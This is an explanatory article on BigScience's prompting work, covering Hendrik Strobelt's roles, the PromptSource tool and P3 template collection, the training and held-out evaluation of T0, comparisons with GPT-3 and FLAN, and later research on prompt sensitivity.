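# Hendrik Strobelt and BigScience's work on prompting: PromptSource, T0 and PromptIDE

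## Strobelt's place in BigScience, 2021 to 2022

Hendrik Strobelt is a computer scientist at IBM Research who builds visual tools for examining language models, which are programs that predict and generate text. In 2021 and 2022 he took part in BigScience, an open research collaboration to build a large language model. He co-chaired its working group on visualization and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. He was also first author of the paper on PromptIDE, a visual tool for writing and comparing prompts, the texts that give a language model its task. BigScience's two main papers on prompts came from its prompt engineering group, and Strobelt is not an author of either. That group made PromptSource, a tool and collection of written prompts, and used the prompts to train the T0 models.

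### Prompts and why their wording mattered

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most current models predict each token from the ones before it. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, their paper on BigScience's main model, write the probability of a text $x$ of $T$ tokens as a product:

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

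Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. To generate text, a program picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats.

Developers first train such a model on a large body of general text, which is called pretraining. The usual next step was fine-tuning, in which someone collected labelled examples of one task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and trained the model further on them. Fine-tuning works well, but it takes labels, computing time and expertise. The PromptIDE paper, *Interactive and Visual Prompt Engineering for Ad-hoc Task Adaptation* (Strobelt, Webson and colleagues, 2022), gives the example of a journalist covering legal proceedings who wants to find every citation of a certain precedent. Few journalists could annotate a training set for that task.

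Prompting avoids the extra training. *PromptSource* (Nayak, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "She hit a home run. The previous sentence is about ...", which the model continues. If the continuation is "sports", the user takes that as the topic of the sentence. Where a task has a limited set of answers, the user can fix their wordings in advance as answer choices, and a program selects the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. To run the same task on many cases, the user writes a prompt template with blanks that a program fills from each example in a dataset.

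Zero-shot use means giving a model a prompt that only describes a task, with no worked examples, when the model has had no training on that task. OpenAI researchers reported in 2019 that a model trained only on web text could do some tasks this way, and that larger models did them better. Their 2020 paper on GPT-3 popularized the deliberate design of prompts, with or without a few worked examples.

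By 2021 it was clear that a language model's results depended heavily on how the prompt was phrased, which is known as prompt sensitivity. Strobelt and colleagues cite a task on which accuracy differed by more than ten percentage points between the best and worst prompts, even though human editors had approved both. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had reported results for one prompt per dataset, with 63.5% accuracy on RTE, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, tested the base GPT-3 model on RTE with ten prompts. The prompt from OpenAI's paper scored 58.8%, while the other nine did about as well as guessing, with a median of 52.96%. The test covered only one dataset. The drop from 63.5% to 58.8% may have more than one cause, because OpenAI did not disclose whether the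 model it sold was the one in its paper. A change of model cannot explain the gap between the ten prompts, however, since they were all run on the same one.

Picking the best of dozens of prompts requires labelled examples, and as Ethan Perez and colleagues had pointed out in 2021, a model using a prompt chosen that way is no longer strictly zero-shot. Researchers also didn't know quite why prompts worked. The leading hypothesis was that models learn to treat them as instructions, but several researchers had questioned how much success depended on a prompt's meaning.

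### The BigScience collaboration

BigScience grew out of talks in early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of the AI company Hugging Face, Stéphane Requena of GENCI, the French agency for high-performance computing, and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS, the national computing centre that runs the Jean Zay supercomputer. The founders applied for five million hours of GPU time in February and then opened the project to researchers abroad. Once it had more than 200 participants, they organized it as a year-long research workshop. GENCI's grant for the first half of the project came through on 19 April, and the public kickoff followed on 28 April. Tunstall (2021), of Hugging Face, gave these dates in a talk that June.

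BigScience took particle physics as its model. Tunstall compared it with the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, a shared instrument that thousands of researchers use, and asked whether it was time for something similar in AI. Companies had not designed their large models as research tools, academics had trouble getting involved, and questions of bias usually came up only after training. According to Le Scao and colleagues, EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, was the only non-corporate group outside China developing large models of this kind before BigScience.

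Membership kept growing. Webson and colleagues reported 600 researchers from 50 countries, and a few months later Nayak and colleagues reported over 950 from more than 65. Over 1,200 people eventually registered, and hundreds contributed directly to something BigScience released. Le Scao and colleagues give 38 countries for this final tally, fewer than the earlier papers, so the authors must have counted differently. The participants divided into 30 working groups on topics such as data governance, model architecture, evaluation and carbon footprint, and the organizers encouraged people to join more than one.

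Most of the groups worked towards BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. BigScience trained it for three and a half months on Jean Zay, using 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages, and published the model and its code under a licence with conditions on responsible use. BLOOM did better on benchmarks after further training on many tasks written as prompts, the method that the prompt engineering group had developed with T0.

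### Strobelt's roles

Strobelt came to the project from visualization. According to a biography from the Swedish research network ELLIIT, he took his doctorate in that field at the University of Konstanz, held postdoctoral posts at Harvard and New York University, and joined IBM in 2017. The biography lists him as explainability lead at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. He had already co-developed several tools for examining language models. LSTMVis and exBERT display what happens inside two types of network, GLTR shows how predictable each word of a text is to help people spot machine-written passages, and LMdiff compares the predictions of two models.

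The main evidence for what Strobelt did in BigScience is the collaboration's working-group document, a shared file in which people signed up for groups and proposed themselves as chairs. The document lists him as co-chair, with Ryan Teehan, of the group "Interpretability and interaction/visualization". It also lists him as one of 16 members of the workshop organization group, which planned the collaboration's structure, live events, newsletters and forum. Angela Fan, Matthias Gallé and Suzana Ilić chaired that group.

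The file is undated, and participants kept changing it. Its table of contents lists Victor Sanh and Stephen Bach as chairs of prompt engineering, while the group's entry further down still reads "No chair yet". The file is good evidence that Strobelt held these two roles at some point, but not of how long he held them. Its long list of prompt engineering members includes Teehan but not Strobelt.

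The interpretability group meant to build tools and interactive methods that the other groups could use. It had four stated aims:

- to help people debug models, with exBERT as the example
- to help identify bias and reduce it
- to make interactive prototypes in which people and a model write together, as a test of the model under human constraints
- to encourage the training of models whose internal representations are easier to interpret

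A chair's job was mostly to coordinate. Chairs organized decisions, made members feel welcome to propose things, wrote regular summaries, kept the material for newcomers up to date, attended meetings of all the chairs and made sure people followed the code of conduct. If nobody else in a group was active, the chairs were expected to complete a basic version of its task themselves. It is unclear whether Strobelt and Teehan ever had to do this. Their group had close to 70 listed members, but its status line reads only "Kicked off the discussion", and it had no shared resources yet.

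Two later pieces of work are connected with the interpretability group, the second only through its authors. In February 2022 BigScience (2022) opened a code repository of interpretability ideas for Google Summer of Code, a programme that brings newcomers into open-source projects. The introduction refers to a vision for more interpretable language models developed by "a specific group" of the community, and invites newcomers to propose projects in the discussion threads. It contains no individual names, and the last change to the files came six days after the first. In May Teehan, Clinciu and colleagues (2022) presented *Emergent Structures and Training Dynamics in Large Language Models* at BigScience's workshop in Dublin. All seven authors, who do not include Strobelt, are on the interpretability group's member list, which makes the paper the nearest thing to a group publication.

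PromptIDE would have suited the interpretability group's aims well, but Strobelt is the only person on that group's list who worked on it. His colleagues on PromptIDE included Sanh, Albert Webson and Alexander Rush from the prompting work, along with researchers from IBM and Harvard.

### Who wrote what

BLOOM's author list names Strobelt under only one heading, "Prompt Engineering", although he co-chaired the interpretability group. The journal version of *BLOOM* (2024) defines the headings. "Prompt Engineering" covers people who wrote, edited and reviewed prompt templates, as well as people who co-wrote the T0 paper, the PromptSource paper or a 2022 paper by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues. "Evaluation and Interpretability" covers people who helped to evaluate BLOOM or co-wrote one other paper. Chairing the interpretability group was not enough to be listed there, and Teehan also appears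 only under "Prompt Engineering". Strobelt is not among the 11 people under "Organization", the heading for those who coordinated BigScience as a whole.

The BLOOM entry connects Strobelt with prompting without specifying what he did. It cannot be based on the T0 or PromptSource paper, because he is an author of neither. The T0 paper gave authorship to anyone who had contributed accepted prompts for at least three datasets. Strobelt is also absent from its acknowledgements and from its appendix on who did which part of the work. The PromptSource paper thanks Wolf and credits the prompt engineering group, but does not mention Strobelt there either.

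Strobelt could still have made a smaller contribution. Almost 50 people supplied prompts to the collection, far more than the PromptSource paper lists as authors. A public record of BigScience's *promptsource* repository counts 695 commits, or saved changes, by 65 people. It names the 30 most active, and Strobelt is not among them. He may be one of the other 35, who made about two commits each on average. The BLOOM heading would allow for his having written or reviewed a few templates, but that would have been a minor part of the effort.

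According to Webson and colleagues, Sanh and Bach led the prompt engineering group together. Sanh managed the collection of prompts, wrote the code that turned templates and datasets into finished training text, and ran the evaluation systems. Bach developed the prompting tool and its guidelines and led the collection effort. Webson chose the datasets, designed the experiments on the effect of adding more prompts, and led the analysis. Colin Raffel proposed the research direction and trained all the models. Rush helped develop the tool and the language contributors used to write templates. The commit counts fit this account, with 127 for Sanh, 91 for Bach and 41 for Raffel, the three highest.

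## The PromptSource tool and its collection of prompts, 2021 to 2022

BigScience's prompt engineering group built PromptSource in 2021 because it wanted hundreds of prompt templates from many authors, and existing annotation software was made for other tasks. The resulting collection, the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), held about 2,000 English templates for roughly 170 datasets by January 2022. BigScience released both the tool and the templates openly.

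### Why prompts needed their own tool

Most annotation software collects labels, each of which applies to one example. A project can check the labels' quality by having several people label the same examples and calculating how often they agree.

A prompt template is closer to a small computer program. It is a function that takes any example from a dataset and returns two pieces of text:

$$T(\text{example}) = (\text{input}, \text{target})$$

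A template turns each example in a dataset into an input, which the model reads, and a target, which is the answer it should give. A mistake in the template can affect every example, and wording that works for one example may fail on another, so authors need to see their template's output on many examples. Agreement scores aren't useful for judging templates, because Nayak and colleagues wanted people to word the same task differently, and two authors who disagreed might both have done good work.

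The group also had to choose a format for the prompts, which earlier projects had tended to write as code. It tried this and found that Python let prompt writers do anything, but made it hard to work out afterwards what a prompt did, which would hinder later analysis or automatic rewording. Rigid rules would have been easy to analyse, but the group couldn't list enough kinds of rule to cover all the tasks and data formats. It settled on Jinja, a templating language originally designed for producing web pages. The prompt writer types ordinary text and puts the names of dataset fields in double curly braces.

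Jinja is a complete programming language and allows complicated templates, so the group relied on its reviewers to keep them simple. An early version of the contributor guide, *Contributing*, asked authors to put category names such as "sports" in quotation marks inside double braces, so that any program that later reworded the prompts could leave those names unchanged.

### A template applied to one example

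SNLI is a dataset of 570,000 pairs of English sentences. The task is to decide whether the second sentence (the hypothesis) is true, assuming that the first (the premise) is. Label 0 means that it must be true, 1 that the premise leaves it open, and 2 that it is false. Here is an invented example in SNLI's format:

- premise: A woman is playing a violin on a street corner
- hypothesis: A woman is making music
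- label: 0

The author writes this template:

```
If {{premise}} is true, is it also true that {{hypothesis}}? ||| {{answer_choices[label]}}
```

In a separate field, the author lists the answer choices in the order of the labels: yes, maybe, no. PromptSource then fills the blanks. The three vertical bars mark where the input ends and the target begins, and `answer_choices[label]` picks the choice at the label's position, counting from zero. The result is:

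- input: If A woman is playing a violin on a street corner is true, is it also true that A woman is making music?
- target: yes

With label 2 the target would be "no". The input is clumsy, with capital letters in the middle of the sentence. A prompt's author could fix this by converting the fields to lower case with one of Jinja's built-in functions, or by changing the layout. In the project's README, Nayak and colleagues give another SNLI template that avoids the problem by putting the premise on its own line and the hypothesis in quotation marks.

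Some templates suit only part of a dataset. TREC, for example, is a collection of questions sorted into broad and then finer categories by the kind of answer they call for. One template in *Contributing* is for classifying questions by whether they call for a definition, a description, a manner of action or a reason, which makes sense for only one of the broad categories. It therefore begins with `{% if label_coarse == 0 %}` and ends with `{% endif %}`. For questions in other categories it produces no text, and PromptSource skips any example that leaves the input or the target blank. Authors could use the same kind of condition to skip examples with unknown labels. The TREC template also misspells one answer as "Defintion", and would copy the misspelling into every target of that type.

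Other examples have more than one correct answer. For these, the group added a function that either picks one answer at random, in a repeatable way, or makes a separate prompt for each answer.

### Writing, reviewing and the rules

PromptSource ran in a web browser on the contributor's own computer. The work had five steps:

1. Explore the data. In the Browse view, the author reads the dataset's description and looks through examples.
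2. Write. The author types a template in the Sourcing view. Each time the author saves it, its output on the current example appears next to the editor.
3. Document. The author names the template, gives its source, lists the valid answers and suggests ways to score them. The author also records whether the prompt states those answers and whether it sets the task the dataset was made for.
4. Vary. The author writes more templates for the same dataset, changing the wording and sometimes the task.
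5. Review. The author submits the templates as a structured file. They have to pass automatic tests and a check by other contributors before they join the collection.

The Browse view was useful again during review because it shows each original example beside the finished prompt and highlights the inserted text. A third view, Helicopter, shows the number of templates for each dataset, so contributors could see where more were needed. The group also kept a spreadsheet where people marked a dataset yellow to claim it and green once they had submitted their templates.

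The group had no score for prompt quality, so it relied on written rules that reviewers enforced. Both input and target had to be in natural language, with no prompts made of pure code, and a non-specialist adult had to be able to understand the task. Webson and colleagues also removed prompts that required counting or numbered positions. If a dataset recorded an answer by its position in a passage, the model had to copy out the words instead.

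The group encouraged contributors to write 5 to 10 or more varied templates per dataset, to find out whether a model trained on varied wordings would perform better on new ones. Contributors could also reverse a task, for instance by asking for a question that fits a given answer, as long as they recorded the change. Each part of a dataset had an average of 7.6 templates, of which 5.6 kept to the original task.

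Two rules dealt with answers. The group asked prompt writers to list the valid answers in some of their prompts, because prompts without them tended to do worse in early experiments. Nayak and colleagues give no figures for the difference. The target had to contain only the answer. A phrase like "The answer is" belonged in the input, because otherwise the same answer could take several equally good forms. According to the guide, evaluation programs also often checked only the first word, so the target for TREC should be "Person" and not "A person".

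### How the group collected P3

The group put out an open call to researchers and held an open hackathon to cover as many English datasets as possible. (*BLOOM* mentions a series of hackathons.) The T0 and PromptSource papers give separate counts of the result:

| Count by | Contributors | Institutions | Countries | Templates | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webson and colleagues (T0) | 36 | 24 | 8 | 2,073 | 177 |
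| Nayak and colleagues (PromptSource) | almost 50 | more than 25 | 10 | 2,052 | 170 |

Neither paper explains why the second count includes more people but slightly fewer templates. The averages are closer than they look, because Webson and colleagues report 11.7 templates per dataset, while Nayak and colleagues report 7.6 per subset, and the 170 datasets have 269 subsets in total.

The totals probably overstate the number of different wordings in P3, because *Contributing* advised authors to copy their templates to other datasets with the same format. For example, they could copy a template from SNLI to MNLI, since both are sets of sentence pairs.

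P3 was limited to English, and the group left out datasets with potentially harmful content. Its contributors came from the research community, so specialists decided what a non-specialist would understand. Reviewers could catch a broken or confusing template, but their approval did not show how well it would work with a model.

### MetaICL and multilingual models

Other researchers soon used P3 for purposes it was not designed for. In *MetaICL*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) studied in-context learning, where the prompt includes worked examples of the task. They trained GPT-2 Large, which has 770 million parameters, on sequences of solved examples followed by one more case to answer. They had deliberately avoided templates, which they considered laborious to write and unstable in their effects, but then tested whether P3's templates would help.

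P3 had templates for 32 of the 61 training tasks used by Min and colleagues, 267 templates in all. When trained on those 32 tasks and tested on 12 new ones, the best version of MetaICL averaged 42.2 points without templates, 45.3 with one per training task and 46.9 with all of them. A comparison model trained without worked examples scored 35.7 without templates, 32.6 with one per task and 37.1 with the full set. Both models did better with many templates than with one, which fits BigScience's reasons for collecting several per dataset. The best version of MetaICL scored higher, at 49.1, when trained on all 61 tasks without templates. Min and colleagues thought the extra training tasks were the likely reason, though the comparison is rough because that score comes from 26 test tasks instead of 12.

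Nayak and colleagues also report that a multilingual project used PromptSource's English prompts as a basis for prompts in other languages. The project was Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues' *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models* (2021), which trained models on 30 languages. However, native speakers among its authors wrote the templates for its main comparison of prompts, so it is unclear how much the project drew on P3.

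Their results did offer some evidence on whether an English-only collection could be useful for other languages. On XNLI, a multilingual task like SNLI, an English template averaged 45.2% across English, Chinese, Spanish and Hindi without worked examples, while templates in the same language as the examples averaged 41.7%. For Chinese sentences, the Chinese template scored 33.5%, about the same as guessing, and the English one scored 48.5%. For Spanish sentences, the Spanish template did better, with 46.2% against 37.5% for the English one. These scores come from only 400 examples per language.

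*Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022), by Niklas Muennighoff, Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues, introduced xP3, BigScience's extension of P3. The group added 30 multilingual datasets to P3, so that the collection covered all 46 of BLOOM's languages and included translation and programming tasks, but kept the prompts in English. A variant, xP3mt, had many of its prompts machine-translated into the language of the data. The group trained BLOOM further on xP3 to make BLOOMZ, and did the same with Google's multilingual mT5 models to make mT0. To test the models, the group picked five PromptSource templates at random for each dataset and reported the median score, without tuning the wording.

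Training on the English-only P3 improved BLOOM's score on multilingual sentence completion by over 50%, although none of the training datasets was for that task. Training on xP3 gave even better results, in English as well as other languages. The models also improved in languages that nobody had deliberately included in their training, such as Thai, which made up only about 0.006% of the sample of BLOOM's training text that the group checked.

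English prompts generally worked best for BLOOMZ, even with text in other languages. On XNLI, training on xP3mt raised the largest BLOOMZ model's accuracy with human-translated prompts by roughly four percentage points, but lowered its accuracy with English prompts by about as much. The 13-billion-parameter mT0 model improved with both kinds of prompts. It also beat the 176-billion-parameter BLOOMZ on the held-out tasks, which Sutawika and colleagues attributed to mT5's design and longer pretraining.

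### Upkeep and a check of the templates in 2026

PromptSource is no longer actively maintained. The repository that Nayak and colleagues set up was last changed on 23 October 2023, and by September 2025 it had 43 open issues, although BigScience had not formally archived it. In a year with no new issues or proposed changes, the repository still gained 244 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, and the package was downloaded 255 times in a month. The README still lists Python 3.7 as a requirement for running the template editor, though official support for that version ended in 2023.

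The templates refer to dataset fields by name, so they stop working when a dataset changes. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) reused P3 and the T0 paper's division of tasks in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, but replaced two training datasets because the current versions didn't work with most of the templates. Four of the 12 templates for COPA, a test of cause and effect, also failed. BigScience had also published the finished inputs and targets used to train T0, which don't depend on the templates still working.

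Sadrieh and Štefánik checked the templates by hand and removed any that were inapplicable or changed the type of task. This cut the number from 405 to 304 across their 48 training datasets and from 125 to 114 across 11 test datasets. TREC dropped from 18 to 5. Some P3 templates were written to change the task, so the quarter removed from the training datasets is not an error rate. But researchers who need every template to set the same task can't use P3 as it stands.

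They used the remaining templates to test whether varied training makes models less sensitive to wording, in four Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Training on several templates per dataset generally beat training on one. When each training step used a single template, the smallest Llama model's score on the worst template rose from 0.21 to 0.36, measured by overlap with the correct answer. On the larger Llama model, several methods lowered the worst score. Under every method, the gap between the best and worst templates remained at 40 to 57% of performance.

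## Training and testing T0 on the collected prompts

BigScience's prompt engineering group used P3 to train T0, a language model with 11 billion parameters released in October 2021. The group tested whether multitask prompted training, in which a model trains on many tasks at once in the form of prompts and answers, makes it better at tasks it wasn't trained on. It also tested whether training on more prompts makes the model less sensitive to a prompt's wording. The paper on T0 appeared at the ICLR conference in 2022.

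A popular explanation of why large language models could do new tasks was that web text contains examples of many tasks, so a model may learn the tasks as a by-product of learning to predict the text. In the T0 paper, Sanh, Webson and colleagues pointed out that some of these examples are quite explicit. A website that lists trivia questions with their answers, for instance, is training data for question answering. Their first question was whether deliberate training on tasks could give a much smaller model the same ability to do new tasks.

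### Holding out whole tasks

A new dataset is a weak test if the model has already practised the same task on another one. The group therefore sorted 62 datasets into 12 tasks and kept every dataset for four of the tasks out of T0's training:

- natural language inference: deciding whether one sentence follows from another
- coreference resolution: working out what a pronoun refers to
- sentence completion: choosing the most plausible continuation
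- word sense disambiguation: deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences

The group held out language inference from training because most people can do it without practice, and sentence completion because it may be too similar to inference. They also did not train T0 on any dataset that OpenAI had used to evaluate GPT-3, so that they could compare the two models fairly.

The boundaries between tasks were partly a matter of judgement. The group left paraphrase identification in the training set, although some researchers consider it too close to inference. Sanh and colleagues argued that a paraphrase has to hold in both directions, while an inference has to hold in only one. One member of the group read through two inference datasets, RTE and ANLI, and found almost no pairs that were also paraphrases. Some question-answering datasets may still have contained questions that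 amount to inference or coreference, because the group could not inspect them all.

The group also searched the model's pretraining text for test material. It found matches for about 9% of HellaSwag, a sentence completion dataset, and for 5.2% of RTE's hypotheses, mostly short facts such as "Paris is the capital of France".

### From T5 to T0

T0 is based on Google's T5, which has one network that reads the input and another that writes the output. Google had pretrained T5 on a trillion tokens of web text by removing pieces and training the model to fill the gaps. It then trained T5 on another 100 billion tokens to continue ordinary text, which produced a second version called T5+LM. The group trained T0 from T5+LM and also used T5+LM as the baseline.

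The three main models differ only in their training data. T0 was trained on 39 datasets, T0+ on 49, including some from GPT-3's evaluation, and T0++ on 55, with further additions from the SuperGLUE benchmark. Some of the added datasets belonged to held-out tasks, so not all of the scores for T0+ and T0++ are zero-shot. None of the three models was trained on natural language inference.

The largest training datasets had over a hundred times as many examples as the smallest and would have dominated the mixture. The group limited them with a sampling rule. For a dataset with $n$ examples and $k$ templates, the size $w$ used for sampling was:

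$$w = \begin{cases} n & \text{if } n \le 500{,}000 \\ 500{,}000 / k & \text{if } n > 500{,}000 \end{cases}$$

A dataset of two million examples with 10 templates therefore counted as 50,000 examples. Under the rule as the paper words it, a dataset of 400,000 examples would, oddly, count eight times as much as the larger one, because it would keep its full size.

A training run took about 27 hours on Google's TPU chips. The group decided when to stop by checking scores on the training tasks, so the held-out tasks did not influence the choice.

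### Scoring answers and prompts

For tasks with answer choices, a program scored each choice by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. If $x$ is the input and the choice $a$ consists of tokens $a_1$ to $a_m$, its score is:

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(a_i \mid x, a_{<i})$$

Each extra token can only lower the sum of log-probabilities, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. For example, a two-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has an overall probability of 0.25, so it ranks below a one-token answer with a probability of 0.3. The group did not correct for length, whereas PromptIDE averages the score over the answer's tokens.

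Each held-out dataset had up to 15 prompts. To keep the test strictly zero-shot, the group ran them all instead of picking the best. It reported the median accuracy, roughly what a user could expect from a typical prompt. It also reported the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, to measure how much accuracy varied between prompts.

### Results on held-out tasks

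The table gives median accuracy in percent. The guessing column shows the accuracy expected from picking an answer choice at random, with each equally likely. "T0, one prompt" is a version trained with a single prompt per dataset.

| Task | Dataset | Guessing | T5+LM | T0, one prompt | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | RTE | 50 | 51.8 | 79.2 | 81.2 |
| Language inference | CB | 33 | 33.9 | 50.9 | 78.6 |
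| Language inference | ANLI, round 1 | 33 | 32.9 | 40.1 | 44.7 |
| Language inference | ANLI, round 2 | 33 | 32.9 | 38.2 | 39.4 |
| Language inference | ANLI, round 3 | 33 | 33.8 | 39.3 | 42.4 |
| Coreference | WSC | 50 | 57.7 | 56.3 | 64.4 |
| Coreference | Winogrande | 50 | 50.7 | 57.2 | 60.5 |
| Sentence completion | COPA | 50 | 55.0 | 87.5 | 90.8 |
| Sentence completion | HellaSwag | 25 | 27.7 | 33.3 | 33.6 |
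| Sentence completion | Story Cloze | 50 | 48.9 | 93.0 | 94.7 |
| Word sense | WiC | 50 | 50.2 | 54.9 | 57.2 |

These scores are now of historical interest, but the answer to the first question is fairly clear from them. T5+LM did little better than guessing on most of the datasets, and T0 beat it on all 11. The gain varied a lot. T0 did well on RTE, COPA and Story Cloze but was still weak on ANLI and WiC.

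T0 also matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 datasets with about a sixteenth as many parameters. The comparison favoured GPT-3 in that OpenAI had reported its score for only one prompt per dataset, which Sanh and colleagues believed was the best prompt OpenAI had found, while T0's scores are medians across prompts. It favoured T0 in that T0 had been trained on dozens of labelled datasets, while GPT-3 had only been pretrained.

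The two exceptions were Winogrande and HellaSwag. The task in HellaSwag is to choose the best continuation of a passage, which is close to what language models do in pretraining. When the group removed the instructions and left only the passage, T0's median HellaSwag score rose from 33.65% to 57.93%.

The group also tested the models on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection that researchers had designed to be difficult for language models. At least one of the T0 models beat all of Google's baseline models on 13 of the tasks. T0++, which was trained on more data than T0, scored higher than T0 on 10 of the 14 but lower on all three logic tests. T0++ answered "yes" when asked whether the earth is flat and whether vaccines cause autism.

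### More prompts and more datasets

For the second question, the group trained versions of T0 on the same datasets for the same number of steps and changed only the number of prompts. It then compared T0, T0+ and T0++ on the five language inference datasets to see the effect of adding training datasets. The paper gives these counts:

| Change in training | Median rose | Spread fell |
|---|---|---|
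| From 1 prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 | 8 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Adding prompts for altered tasks (average 8.03) | 9 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| From 39 datasets to 49 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| From 49 datasets to 55 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Training on more prompts per dataset raised accuracy and reduced prompt sensitivity, though not on every dataset. Even prompts that changed the task were useful, such as those asking the model to write a document that fits a summary. But most of the gain in accuracy came from the first prompt. On RTE, training with one prompt per dataset raised the median by 27 points, and the rest added only two. CB is the main exception, where the first prompt added 17 points and the others added 28.

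The evidence on adding datasets is weaker than the counts suggest, because the counts do not match the full results in the paper's appendix. In those results, going from 39 to 49 datasets raised the median on only two of the five test datasets and lowered it on the other three, including a drop from 81.2% to 65.0% on RTE. Going from 49 to 55 raised the median on all five. The appendix also shows the median rising on 8 datasets, not 9, after the group added prompts for altered tasks.

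The interquartile range can also mislead when read alone. On ANLI, some prompts always did badly, so the spread widened when the others improved. On RTE, GPT-3's interquartile range was only 1.28 points, but nine of its ten prompts did about as well as guessing. A model that gave the same answer to every question would score about as well and have no spread at all, so GPT-3's small spread is not evidence of robustness. Sanh and colleagues concluded that T0 was more robust than GPT-3, which seems right, but only because T0 could do the task with most of its prompts.

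### The disagreement with FLAN

A month before T0's release, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) introduced FLAN, a Google model trained in much the same way, in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. FLAN had 137 billion parameters and also drew on 62 datasets, with ten templates for each. Google trained a separate model for each held-out group of tasks, while BigScience held out four tasks at once from a single model. Google was stricter about paraphrase tasks, which it removed from training before testing on natural language inference.

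T0, at less than a tenth of FLAN's size, did better than FLAN on RTE and CB, about as well on COPA and Story Cloze, and worse on ANLI and Winogrande. The two groups disagreed on two points about the method.

One question was whether the training worked for small models. Wei and colleagues trained FLAN at five sizes and found that models with 8 billion parameters or fewer got worse at held-out tasks. They suggested that learning about 40 tasks might use up all of a small model's capacity. T0 was only slightly larger, but it improved on every held-out task. Sanh and colleagues thought T5's pretraining might explain the difference, since learning to fill gaps in text had repeatedly proved more effective than the next-word prediction used for FLAN.

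Later evidence counts against a simple minimum model size. Sadrieh and Štefánik trained four small Llama and Qwen models on P3. These are next-word predictors like FLAN, and all four improved on the held-out tasks. The average word-overlap score of the 1-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 0.051 to 0.479. Part of this gain probably came from learning to answer in the expected form, which the Llama models mostly failed to do before training on P3. The newer models also had far more pretraining than FLAN, so it remains unclear why FLAN's smaller versions got worse.

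The other disagreement was about the number of prompts. Sanh and colleagues reported that Google had found a negligible difference from adding more templates per dataset, and they suspected that FLAN's templates were too alike. FLAN always listed the answer choices after the word "OPTIONS", for example, while P3's prompts could present them in any way. Google listed the choices because a model may divide its probability among many ways of saying "yes", which makes "yes" itself look less likely than it should. The BigScience group did not test its hypothesis about FLAN's templates by training on both sets.

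### Irrelevant and misleading prompts

Better scores on new tasks do not prove that a model follows its instructions. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (2021), Albert Webson, who was also one of T0's lead authors, and Pavlick tested whether models do, using more than 30 templates for language inference. Some templates described the task properly, for example by putting "Are we justified in saying that" before the second sentence. Others described a different task, inserted an irrelevant sentence about cooking, or had no instructions at all.

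When trained on 4 to 256 examples, the models learned just as fast with irrelevant templates as with proper ones. This held for every model, including T0, and GPT-3 showed the same pattern with 16 examples in its prompt. Misleading templates gave mixed results, and the models did much worse with templates that had no instructions.

The zero-shot results were a little better for T0. The 3-billion-parameter version did about equally well with proper and misleading instructions. The 11-billion-parameter version did no better with proper instructions than with mildly misleading ones, such as a request to judge whether one sentence paraphrases the other. T0++ was the only model that did significantly better with proper instructions than with every other kind. Yet it scored 78% on RTE when the prompt asked "Is that grammatically correct?", the same as with a proper question. RTE's sentences are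 all grammatical, so a model that answered the question asked would say "yes" every time and score 52.7%.

The answer choices mattered more than the instructions. With ALBERT, a much smaller model, swapping "yes" and "no" lowered median accuracy by 22.2 points after 32 examples. T0 learned faster from an irrelevant question with "yes" and "no" as answers than from a proper question with "cat" and "dog".

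Webson and Pavlick argued that the models were not simply ignoring the prompts, because templates without instructions did worse. They concluded that prompts affect the models but don't work as instructions do for people. Wei and colleagues had found that FLAN did substantially worse on new tasks when its training data contained no instructions. The two findings are compatible, because instructions can help in training even if the model later responds to only part of their meaning. The T0 paper took no position on why prompts work, and claimed only that they are a natural format for multitask training and that the training helps with new tasks.

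### Later research on prompt sensitivity

Other researchers could use the released T0 model and prompts to try to reduce its remaining sensitivity to prompt wording. In *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2022) had T0 answer unlabeled examples with one prompt, then trained it to give the same answers with another.

A model can reach perfect agreement by giving one answer to everything, which would make it useless. To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters and chose when to stop with Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

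$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}$$

$\bar{P}$ is how often the answers from pairs of prompts agree, and $\bar{P}_e$ is how often they would agree if drawn at random in the same overall proportions. If the model starts giving the same answer to everything, chance agreement rises too, and kappa falls.

The method improved the 3-billion-parameter T0 on 9 of the 11 datasets, by up to 10.6 points when the prompts' predictions were combined. The largest gain was on RTE, where the researchers had tuned their settings using labelled data, so the gains of about four points on the first two rounds of ANLI are probably more typical.

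This kind of training may not carry over to other tasks. Sadrieh and Štefánik tested a related method that penalizes disagreement between prompts during ordinary multitask training. It made the Llama models more consistent on tasks like those in training, but the advantage disappeared on held-out ones. It mostly did no better than training on varied templates one at a time. Mixing all the templates for an example into one training step worked less well, because they pushed 57 to 64% of the model's parameters in conflicting directions.

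Newer models have had far more training in following instructions, but *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, concludes that prompt sensitivity persists in a different form. Later models depend less on carefully chosen examples, but phrasing, the requested output format or the available tools can still affect their responses.

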